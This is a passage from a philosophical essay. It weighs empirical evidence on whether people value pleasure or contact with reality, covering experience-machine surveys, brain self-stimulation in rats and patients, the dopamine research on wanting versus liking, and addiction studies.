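Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that philosophers should also ask people to imagine that they are already in the machine and can leave. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried this on 72 American undergraduates. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes the story they read. A Mr Smith comes to your door and apologises because someone has plugged you into an experience machine by mistake, and everything you remember came from its program. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay and have your memory of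 the conversation erased.

De Brigard divided the students into three groups of 24 and told each group something different about the real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results, which can be set against what two simple theories predict:

| What students read about their real life | Prediction if only reality counts | Prediction if only pleasure counts | Share who chose to leave |
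|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leave | Depends what they imagine | 54% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum security prison | Leave | Stay | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | Leave | Leave, if they expect to enjoy it | 50% |

Neither theory fits the Monaco group, half of whom chose to stay in the machine even though leaving would have given them reality and, presumably, more pleasure. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present state of affairs because it is the present one. He concludes that people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine is no evidence that they value contact with reality.

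The two versions of the question can be combined to estimate how much this bias explains. Suppose that some people choose reality wherever they start (*R*), some choose the machine wherever they start (*M*), some keep whatever they already have (*S*), and nobody wants a change for its own sake. Then:

share who refuse to enter = *R* + *S* = 84%

share who agree to leave = *R* = 54%

So *S* is 30% and *M* is the remaining 16%. On these figures, attachment to the present life accounts for just over a third of the refusals, and a steady preference for reality accounts for the rest. If attachment explained all of them, hardly anyone would have chosen to leave.

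The estimate is rough because a group of 24 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. The two questions also went to different students. Nozick's machine would provide a much better life than the present one, while De Brigard's supplies the life the student already has. Some of those who left may also have expected something better or been curious.

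In another version, De Brigard told students that their life outside was "not at all like" the one they had known, and 59% stayed. That lowers *R* to 41% and raises *S* to 43%. But Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine also means losing everyone one knows. When he stressed having to start again from nothing, 71% of a more varied sample from two countries chose to stay. A woman who stays because she cannot bear to lose her husband has more than a preference for the familiar, even if he is part of a program. She may doubt the story she has been told, or love him whatever he is made of.

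The prison result is easy to misuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% as evidence of status quo bias without mentioning the prison. A student who would happily leave for an ordinary life might well stay to avoid a cell. Her choice would show only that she would not accept every hardship to live in reality.

In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion to the explanation. Someone who dislikes gambles will refuse both to enter an unfamiliar machine and to leave a familiar one, so the reversed story cannot separate caution from attachment. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life, but they are weaker evidence about Nozick's machine because they know the world is virtual and can log off.

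### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's story gives the machine the advantage that reality had as the status quo. Weijers tried to write a scenario that gave neither this advantage. In his scenario, reprinted in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017), a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between them for good, and either way he will forget the choice and believe that he is in reality. Of 77 students, 55% said that the machine was the best thing for Boris.

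Weijers got from 16% acceptance to 55% in steps, using a separate group of students for each version:

| Change to the scenario | Rise in acceptance |
|---|---|
| Fewer distractions than in Nozick's story, but still choosing for oneself | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger | 12 points |
| The stranger has already spent half his life in a machine | 12 points |

Only the last step directly addresses the status quo. Weijers thinks choosing for a stranger also reduces the bias, since the chooser has no stake in the stranger's present life. Löhr (2018) notes in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently, which looks inconsistent.

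People who choose differently for a stranger than for themselves need not be biased. A man may advise a stranger to take the better-paid of two jobs while keeping his own badly paid job at a hospice because he cares about the patients. He doesn't know what the stranger cares about, so he recommends what would be good for nearly anyone, and pleasure fits that description. Choosing for Boris may remove bias, but it also removes the particular people and projects for whose sake someone who holds the outcome view would refuse the machine.

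In an earlier run of the experiment, in 2011, Boris still made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose it for him. In the later version he only felt as if he did, and 55% chose it. That difference could easily be chance, so the comparison is at most weak evidence about whether people care that his decisions are real.

Rowland mainly objects that the machine in the Boris scenario offers far more pleasure than reality. Someone could value reality for its own sake and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it, a position he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. He therefore gave 81 online workers a version in which both lives would be equally happy and long, and the machine would never break down. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or still thought that life inside would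 be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

A second problem, which is harder to answer, is that when real and unreal options are equally pleasant, as with the real and forged archives, a hedonist with the slightest doubt about hedonism loses nothing by picking reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the *Freebie Problem*. Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be very small. The written explanations help a little, because someone picking reality just in case would be unlikely to write that it matters in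 itself.

### The main results together

| Survey | Respondents | Version | Chose machine or pill | Chose reality or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | 79 students | Nozick's 1974 story | 16% | 84% |
| Weijers (2013) | 77 students | Boris, with far more pleasure in the machine | 55% | 45% |
| Rowland | 81 online workers | Boris, with equal pleasure | 10% | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | 140 US online workers | Own choice, machine already tried | 42% | 58% |
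| Weijers (2018) | 101 US online workers | The same, but family and friends have their own machines | 68% | 32% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already inside, real life not described | 46% | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already inside, real life in prison | 87% | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already inside, real life in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | General survey | Machine | 29% | 71% |
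| Hindriks and Douven | General survey | Experience pill | 53% | 47% |
| PhilPapers | 1,642 philosophers | "Would you enter?" | 13% | 77% |

### Fear, duty and dislike of the tank

Many people refuse because they do not accept the scenario as described. Weijers asked his students to explain their choices, and about 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine rejected one of its conditions, for instance because they worried that it would break down or fail to deliver. Another 10% seemed to add frightening features of their own. If no student did both, excluding these students would remove about 29 of the 66 refusals. That would leave 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, which is still a refusal rate of 74%.

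That figure depends on students knowing their own reasons, and Weijers accepts that some may have made up a reason afterwards. It also depends on his judgement in sorting those reasons. He counted the complaint that the machine is "scary or unnatural" as overactive imagination, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nozick objected to the machine partly because it is artificial.

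Philosophers are no better than other people at accepting the story. In Löhr's study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of this kind, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who chose it, and the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. The 77% in the PhilPapers survey is therefore not an expert verdict that should override everyone else's answers.

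Duties to other people also influence the answers, although Nozick told readers to set them aside. One of Weijers's students wrote "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in Löhr's study wrote about being unable to ignore "my husband and son". Weijers's 2018 survey tested this by telling a second group that all their family and friends had already accepted machines. Participants would never be in contact with these people again, but any who plugged in would experience the company of improved versions of them. In this group 32% refused, compared with 58% in the first.

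With the family gone, nobody needs looking after, but real life has also become lonelier. A hedonist can say that fewer people chose reality because it had become less pleasant. On the outcome view, many people had wanted reality for the company of particular people, which neither choice could now give them. Both accounts fit the fall of 26 points. The remaining 32% are harder for the hedonist to explain, because they would give up both the pleasure and the apparent company of everyone they love to stay in a reality without those people. Some may have pictured making new friends, but nothing in the story suggests that the new friends would be better company than the machine's.

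Weijers also looked for traits that predict refusal. The odds of refusing were about 42% lower for each extra point on a question about how often someone had felt depressed in the past week, and they were also lower among people more interested in virtual reality. He tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression is what we would expect if people weigh pleasure against reality, since a depressed person has more to gain from the machine.

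To test whether the apparatus put people off, Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with an "experience pill", and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. But someone who takes the pill feels wonderful while still seeing the real world and talking to real people, so more people may have accepted because they would not lose contact with reality. A pill that put people into a complete simulated life would be a better test, because it would remove only the tank and the electrodes.

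It is harder to test whether people fail to imagine how good the machine would feel. Weijers asked his respondents to suppose that they had tried one, but they had no real memory of the bliss to draw on. Even in those versions, 58% of online workers refused for themselves and 45% of students refused for Boris. Some of them might have changed their minds if they had actually used the machine.

### A simulated life and bare pleasure

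None of these surveys tested whether people would accept a wire, which would give them pleasure without the machine's adventures or false beliefs. Someone who wants the adventures could accept the machine and refuse the wire, while someone who hates being deceived might do the opposite. That person could enjoy an hour of stimulation in the evening while still knowing what was causing the pleasure and where her children were. The 84% who refused Nozick's machine might therefore include many people who would accept a wire, especially if it didn't affect the rest of their lives.

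The pill is closer to a wire of that kind, and about half of the people offered it accepted. Because someone can take the pill and still go to work the next morning, it is a poor guide to wireheading like Jennison's, where pleasure replaces everything else.

### From a tick in a box to a real choice

Smith doubted that any survey could settle the matter, because filling in a form does not put people in the state of mind they would have in front of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, since people think more clearly when they are not frightened or tempted. It is an advantage for learning what people would endorse on reflection, but a disadvantage for predicting what they would do.

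People mispredict their own choices in simpler cases. *What we say and what we do* compared real and hypothetical versions of a choice between keeping money and sparing another person electric shocks. Participants kept more of the money when the choice was real. If saying that one would choose reality also sounds admirable, more people may say it than would do it. Fear would have the opposite effect, because people who accept the machine on a form might back out when they saw the tank.

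Virtual reality could bring the question closer to a real choice. *The Science Fiction Science Method (2025)* ranks ways of studying future technologies by how realistic they are, from a written description, through virtual reality, to a full physical simulation, and asks when the written description is enough. The surveys of the experience machine all use written descriptions, the least realistic method. *Virtual Morality* randomly assigned 60 members of the public either to judge a moral dilemma or to act in it in virtual reality. A similar study could let people spend an afternoon in a pleasant virtual world and then ask whether they wanted to stay another day, though that would still be far from a choice for life. People with electrodes in their brains have made real choices, but about electrical stimulation rather than a simulated life.

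Students and American online workers also don't represent everyone. PsyPost's *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* describes a study by Kuba Krys and colleagues of 13,546 people in 61 countries, which suggests that the priority people give to happiness varies with their culture. Most of the participants were university students, and the study was not about experience machines, but it gives a reason to expect different answers in different countries.

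### How the three views fare

The hedonist view is hard to defend as a claim about what everybody wants. Half of De Brigard's students turned down Monaco, 45% of Weijers's students chose the less pleasant life for Boris, and a third of his online workers preferred a reality without their families. Bias and disbelief can explain many of these answers, and Silverstein can add that people would be better off if they chose differently. But the hedonist view is right about what people want only if some explanation of this kind covers every sincere refusal.

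The outcome view requires only that some people want some things besides experience, and the surveys make that likely. They give much less support to the idea that most people value contact with reality more than pleasure. Refusal falls from 84% to 45% when the scenario is revised to remove confounding details and concerns a stranger, and to 32% when family and friends are out of reach.

The mixed view fits the pattern best, because choices change with the amount of pleasure at stake. Under equal pleasure 90% chose reality for Boris, and under very unequal pleasure only 45% did. The results fit less well with the idea that 55% of people are pure hedonists and the rest care about reality above all. Pure hedonists would have no reason to prefer either life when the pleasure was equal. If they had picked at random, about 27% of Rowland's respondents would have chosen the machine, but only 10%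 did, nearly all of them by mistake or misreading. This comparison is only suggestive, because slight doubts about hedonism could have led them all to choose reality, and especially because the two groups came from different populations.

The mixed view also fits the results more easily than its rivals, since with suitable weights it could match almost any set of percentages. A stricter test would be to ask the same people the Boris question several times, starting with equal pleasure and making the machine slightly more pleasant each time. If the mixed view is right, most of them should choose reality at first and switch at some point. Each person's switching point would show how much pleasure they would give up for contact with reality.

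## What animals and people do when pleasure can be switched on

Researchers have been putting stimulating electrodes into brains since the 1950s. Although nobody has built an experience machine, rats and a small number of people have therefore made real choices about something close to wireheading. Researchers can easily count those choices, but measuring how much pleasure the rats and people felt is much harder.

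### Rats with a pedal

James Olds was testing a rat in an open enclosure, using a button to send quarter-second bursts of current into its brain, when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). He and Peter Milner then let rats turn on the current themselves by pressing a pedal. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain, spent 75% to 92% of their time responding when the pedal delivered current and 6% to 21% when it did not, according to a set of school revision notes, SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

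In the experiments described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), stepping on the pedal gave a rat at most half a second of current, and it had to let go and press again to get more. Unrewarded rats still pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was under the only opening they could look out of, but after that they pressed about five times an hour or less. Rewarded rats pressed at least 200 times an hour, so Olds could easily tell when the current was rewarding. With electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and other drives, rats often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. The highest rates, from a site in the midbrain, reached 7,000 an hour, or nearly two presses a second.

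Olds at first thought that the small box might be making the rats press compulsively. He therefore put rats that had not eaten for 24 hours into a maze, where one group ran for food and another for stimulation. The stimulation group learned where the current was and went to get it faster each day. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three.

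Olds also measured how much pain the rats would accept. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats accepted much more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food accepted for a meal. In some cases, Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as the hunger.

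### An hour a day or all day long

How much a rat pressed depended on where its electrode was and on how long it had access to the pedal.

| Electrode | Access | What Olds observed |
|---|---|---|
| Back of the hypothalamus | One hour a day | About 5,000 presses an hour, steady for months |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 48 hours without a break | One rat pressed over 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate |
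| Septal area | One hour a day | One rat pressed about 1,000 times an hour |
| Septal area | 24 hours without a break | The same rat pressed about 1,000 times in the whole day |

The septal rat's average fell from 1,000 presses an hour to about 42 when it could press all day. Olds thought that rats like this one were truly sated, as an animal is after a meal. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of satiety and kept pressing for as long as they physically could.

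In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats about an hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats could get food at no other time. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved, while rats with electrodes in the septal area generally ate enough to live.

This is the best evidence for the popular image of a rat that presses a lever until it dies. But the short session contributed to the result, because time spent at one lever left less for the other, and a rat that put off eating had to wait until the next day. With food available around the clock, it could have eaten during a pause. We also have no reason to think that a rat foresees its own starvation, so it was not choosing bliss over life as a person accepting Jennison's droud would be.

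### Robert Heath's patients

People can report what stimulation feels like, but most of the early reports come from a programme with serious ethical and scientific faults. The psychiatrist Robert Heath ran it at Tulane University in New Orleans. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) describes how the work began in 1950 as a treatment for schizophrenia, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients.

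Heath's best-known patient, "B-19", was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* gives Heath's account of giving him a button that stimulated his septal area. B-19 pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested whenever the researchers took the device away. If the 1,500 presses also took three hours, he averaged one about every seven seconds, far slower than Olds's rats.

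Other patients pressed often but enjoyed it less. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado, another early researcher on brain implants, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator for seventeen weeks. Its counter showed that he most often chose a point in the septal area. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. Heath's 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concludes from two patients that people will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

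The ethical objections begin with consent. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath then used the electrodes to try to make him heterosexual, and stimulated his brain while he had sex with a prostitute whom Heath had paid. In *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) regard another experiment by Heath's group as a clear case of mind control. The subject was a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight parts of his brain. The researchers called him "clearly nonnormal" and never wrote that he had consented or understood the purpose. The surgery was also dangerous, and *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* mentions early infections and seizures.

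The press and the profession mostly praised Heath's programme for almost twenty years, and sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The writer Lone Frank still partly defends him as "a gifted, curious scientist", but according to a review of her book in The New York Review of Books, his ambition led him into "dark ethical territory".

These objections also affect how far we can trust the results. A man in custody who depends on his doctor has reasons to report what the doctor hopes to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and "reading what he wanted into the data". The press counts probably show that B-19 wanted the current, but his descriptions of how good it felt are much weaker evidence because they reach us through Heath.

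### A dial for chronic pain

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-documented case of human self-stimulation. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Portenoy and colleagues tested her thinking, hormones, brain waves and brain metabolism with the current on, so the evidence is much more than one doctor's impression. But she is only one patient, and she already had an illness that the stimulation was meant to relieve.

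Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes a clinical description of a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an implant. She usually kept the current at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but never led to orgasm. At its worst, she stimulated herself all day, despite episodes of a racing heart, and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an open sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. In the last two years described, her compulsive use was accompanied by attacks of anxiety, a feeling of being detached from herself, and almost complete inactivity. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon demanded it back.

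She may well have started using the dial for pleasure, but someone following the feeling rule would hardly have chosen the life she had by the end.

### Implants and mood today

In deep brain stimulation, an implanted device sends regular pulses to a chosen part of the brain. Surgeons now use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, but it sometimes affects mood too. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's who found that switching his device on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, which he came to enjoy.

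Stimulation can also make someone seem happy when researchers control the current. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a case in which Delgado and his collaborators stimulated the caudate nucleus, another region deep in the brain, in a reserved man with epilepsy. Within 30 seconds he was talking more than twice as much as before, and he later joked and sang loudly. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes and followed each of three sessions. His behaviour suggests that stimulation can cheer someone up, but he had no chance to show whether he would have chosen it.

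Doctors cannot yet use brain stimulation to produce lasting happiness on demand. In 2017 Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues reported a trial of deep brain stimulation in 90 people with severe depression that other treatments had not relieved. After six months, 20% of those receiving stimulation had improved substantially, compared with 17% of those whose devices were off. Koivuniemi and Otto describe two cases in which stimulation relieved a condition other than the one being treated. In the first, surgeons stimulated the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit, in a man with an anxiety disorder. He stayed anxious, but his dependence on alcohol eased markedly. In the second, a woman treated for depression kept relapsing, but her anorexia disappeared.

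Existing electrodes are therefore very different from the wire in the thought experiment, which has to provide strong pleasure for life. Some relieve symptoms, some produce a short euphoria, and some leave a person wanting more current.

### How wanting and liking come apart

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuit, produced pleasure. Most researchers gave it up only gradually, from the 2000s on. The theory implied that a rat pressing a pedal 5,000 times an hour was presumably feeling great pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain how their own experiments led them to reject it. They now think that dopamine drives wanting, the urge to obtain something, and that other mechanisms produce liking, the pleasure of having it.

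Researchers measure wanting by how hard an animal works for something or how eagerly it approaches it. They measure liking by putting a taste directly into the animal's mouth and watching its face. Human babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Because the animal doesn't have to do anything to get the taste, it can show whether it likes the taste even if it wants nothing.

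Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any reward, and would have starved next to a full dish. But when experimenters put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats do. They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals could make them like sweet tastes more.

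More dopamine increases wanting. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on a discussion site, cites research in which mice with raised dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food and were less easily distracted on the way to it, but showed no greater liking for it when they ate it.

| Who | Change | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Nearly all dopamine destroyed | Disappears | Normal |
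| Mice | Dopamine raised | Rises | No higher |
| People taking amphetamine or cocaine | Dopamine suppressed | Falls | Persists |
| People with Parkinson's disease | Dopamine lost through illness | Often apathetic | Normal ratings of sugar and milkshakes |

Researchers can also reduce pleasure more directly. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave people naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors. Naloxone reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of reward such as money. It also reduced activity in several brain regions when the pictures appeared, but not while people were looking forward to them.

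A rat might lick its lips without feeling anything. Human studies help because people can rate their own pleasure. Responses to salt also link lip-licking to reported pleasure. Both people and rats find very salty water unpleasant, but when their bodies are short of salt, people report enjoying it and rats lick their lips.

### Wanting salt for the first time

Wanting usually goes with liking because animals pursue what they have enjoyed before. In 2009, Amy Tindell and colleagues tested whether animals can want something they have never enjoyed. They taught rats that a signal came before a squirt of intensely salty water, which the rats had always disliked. They then depleted the rats' bodies of salt for the first time in their lives and gave the signal alone. Brain cells that had responded little to the signal before now fired vigorously, as they did for a signal that meant sugar, even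 though the rats had not yet tasted salt while depleted. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* uses the experiment as evidence that people desire more than pleasure.

The experiment refutes the theory that animals want only what has pleased them before. But the rats would have enjoyed the salt if they had got it, so a hedonist can still argue that their brains somehow anticipated this pleasure and that animals want whatever will please them next.

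A study of cocaine users, which Robinson and Berridge retell, is harder to explain that way. The users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce noticeable pleasure or arousal, or a measurable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were trying them equally, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they mistook for a placebo, but did not work for a real placebo. These people had enjoyed larger doses in the past, so pleasure may have helped create the habit, but they neither felt nor expected any during the studies.

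### What pressing a lever can prove

The findings on dopamine weaken the argument, which many people draw from Olds's rats, that because the rats gave up everything for pleasure, animals and perhaps people must value pleasure above all else. A rat at a lever may want the next burst of current intensely but enjoy it very little. One clue is that at a site where rats would stimulate themselves more than 1,000 times an hour, Olds found that the current also made a rat eat almost 50% more. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat whose electrode made it eat also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current simply gave the rat the satisfaction of a good meal, it should not have made the rat hungrier. An electrode that increased wanting would explain both the eating and the lever pressing.

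The same doubt applies to Portenoy's patient. Pressing a button all day shows that something is driving her, but if craving would make her press as much as bliss would, the number of presses gives no reason to favour either explanation. Stimulation can also create a new desire, as it does for the girl in the candy example, so the pressing may show what the electrode has done to her rather than what she valued when she first picked up the device.

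But wanting without liking does not establish the outcome view. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* concludes from the separate brain mechanisms for wanting and liking that "we desire more than pleasure", and gives travel and the success of loved ones as examples. The experiments show that something other than pleasure can move people, but not that this other thing is concern for the world. One commenter on the essay suggested that people might want a burst of dopamine as well as pleasure, in which case a better machine would stimulate both.

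Dopamine often makes animals want odd things. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that approach and investigate a signal for food instead of going to where the food arrives. Some drug users "chase ghosts", picking through pebbles that look like pieces of their drug. Neither the outcome rule nor the feeling rule describes these users well, because someone searching through pebbles isn't pursuing an outcome he cares about or enjoying himself.

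Robinson and Berridge put quotation marks around the "wanting" that depends on dopamine and cues. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that they leave the quotation marks off for ordinary desires, which have a goal that someone could state. A woman who wants her niece to inherit her house has an ordinary desire. The pull she may feel towards the biscuit tin whenever she walks past it is "wanting". Most of the experiments on wanting and liking concern this second kind. A hedonist can therefore accept all of them and still claim that people's considered goals aim at pleasure, and someone who holds the outcome view can accept them and reject that claim.

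### Sweet water or company instead of a drug

Most of Olds's rats had no rewarding alternative to the pedal. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues made rats choose between an injection of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and it also appeared in rats whose cocaine use had been escalating.

The result makes it harder to believe that any animal that tries a strong drug will become addicted. But it offers little support for the outcome view, because saccharin tastes sweet without providing the calories that sweetness normally signals. The rats chose one artificial reward over another. They also taste saccharin at once, while cocaine takes some seconds to act, and animals tend to favour the quicker reward. Also, 6% of the rats did not prefer saccharin, and if people varied in the same way, a similar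 minority would be the ones at risk.

Company is a better candidate for something in the world that an animal might want. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and a short time with another rat. The rats, including those that had scored high on a measure of addiction, chose company so consistently that they almost stopped taking the drug. Their preference weakened when company came after a delay or with a mild punishment. Rats presumably enjoy company, so a hedonist can say they chose the greater pleasure. To separate the two views, an experimenter would need a rat that acts for another rat's benefit and gets nothing out of it, and neither experiment attempted that.

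These results also seem to conflict with those of Routtenberg and Lindy, whose rats neglected food they needed to live. The electrical reward may be stronger than a drug, or the short daily session may explain the difference. Nobody can tell which without an experiment that offers the same animals all of these options on the same schedule.

### Why people keep taking a drug

Human drug use is more varied than the rat experiments suggest. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of those prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who misuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop without help by their thirties or forties. The implications of these figures for human values depend on why the others continue, which is disputed.

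According to one long-standing theory, people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to escape the misery of withdrawal. If so, addiction is close to what hedonists would predict, since avoiding unpleasant experience is half of their view. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but they deny that this is the main cause of addiction, because people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, and because some addictive drugs, such as cocaine, cause only weak withdrawal.

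Their own explanation is that repeated use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to anything associated with the drug. Wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines, and the change can last for years. Wanting also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, but the craving returns as the plane nears its destination and they will soon be able to smoke.

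Other researchers think that addiction is largely habit. Robinson and Berridge quote a story about a man who recommended eating an apple to avoid smoking, and didn't notice he was smoking as he spoke until his visitor pointed it out. If all drug use were that automatic, it would reveal nothing about what people value. But people with addictions often have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price, and they do so with considerable ingenuity, so they are pursuing something, even if it gives them little pleasure.

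The theory still has critics. Some prominent addiction researchers continue to link dopamine with pleasure and argue that addicted people have too little dopamine, which makes everything feel duller. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy drug use may cause the signs of low dopamine, and that some studies don't find these signs. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, a paper from August 2026, calls the theory useful but incomplete because it explains why people want drugs so much but leaves out the processes that normally limit the wanting, such as frustration. Including those processes would add to the theory more than refute it. The most important claim here, that people can want a drug more without liking it more, does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

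### The act and the regret

Many people with addictions sincerely want to stop. If someone injects heroin one night and cries about it the next day, her drug use and her distress are conflicting evidence about what she values.

The argument for trusting what a person does over what she says is that she has to give something up to act, while people who describe their own choices tend to make themselves look good. A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* thinks that what people say they would do is "next to worthless", and predicts that the streets would be deserted if anyone could easily get an experience machine. He expects he would give in too, and feel guilty about it.

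His guilt is a problem for his argument, though, because he would have nothing to feel guilty about if he valued only what the machine gave him. Regret also often leads people to do difficult things, which a count of button presses leaves out. People enter detoxification programmes and go through withdrawal, and Portenoy's patient begged for someone to limit her access to a device she was free to use all day.

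Regret is not always reliable. Portenoy's patient also demanded the stimulator back, and her request for limits may have been as much a passing mood as her craving was. Regret can also come from shame, or from what a family wants to hear. In most cases of addiction, though, regret is a better guide than drug use to what a person would endorse on reflection, even if drug use better predicts what the person will do. This is because regret is more connected to what the person knows and cares about. The cocaine users pressed for a drug while believing that they were getting none, so their pressing did not depend on what they thought it would bring them. An addicted woman's wish to stop usually does depend on her beliefs, and she might well drop it if she learned that the drug was harmless and that her children were not suffering.

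Even so, her regret is consistent with both the outcome view and the hedonist view. Addiction makes most people miserable in the long run, so someone who cared only about her own feelings would have good reason to regret it. Her reasons for regret are more informative. Suppose a mother has neglected her children for a stimulator, and a doctor offers to adjust it so that she will never again feel anxious, guilty or bored while she uses it. If she were troubled only by her misery, the adjustment would solve her problem. If she asks the doctor to remove the device because her children need her, she wants to be there for them, which no adjustment to the current could achieve.

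## What the ancestral environment can and cannot show

For most of human history, a mother who wanted only to feel good would have looked after her children about as well as one who wanted them to thrive, provided that looking after them felt good. She had few other ways to get that feeling in the ancestral environment, the conditions under which human motives evolved. Evolution can therefore explain why people feel strongly about children, food and friends much more easily than it can show whether they want those things or the feelings they get from them.

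### Why pleasure came to track useful things

Most of what helps an animal leave descendants has its effect much later. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of an animal that eats an apple in autumn, stores the sugar as fat, lives on the fat through the winter, mates in spring and has offspring in summer. No animal could work that out in advance. But natural selection could spread genes for a brain in which sweet food immediately triggers a reward signal, so that the animal only had to learn how to get more apples. In the same way, brains came to reward sex, nest building, helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering important truths.

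Evolution could in principle have produced animals that wanted only to reproduce and worked out the rest. They would eat because they knew that parents need food, and give up sweets as soon as sweets did them harm. Yudkowsky sees two obstacles. First, biologists measure reproductive success by inclusive fitness, roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes in later generations, including those its relatives carry. This idea is so abstract that nobody had it before the twentieth century. Second, learning from reward is millions of years older than human planning. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the things that already rewarded them, because a small change to an existing brain could achieve that.

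### Two foragers with equally many descendants

Natural selection acts on motives only through the behaviour they cause. Suppose one forager wants the pleasure of eating figs, and her neighbour wants to be well fed. Both gather the same number of figs from the same tree on the same days, and each raises three children. If a gene caused the difference in their motives, selection would neither spread it nor eliminate it.

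The gene would matter only if the pleasure and the food sometimes came apart, and then its disadvantage would be roughly:

disadvantage = share of lives in which feeling and outcome separate × share of descendants lost by following the feeling

If the first number is zero, the whole product is zero, however important food is to survival.

### Sweeteners, contraception and a common slip

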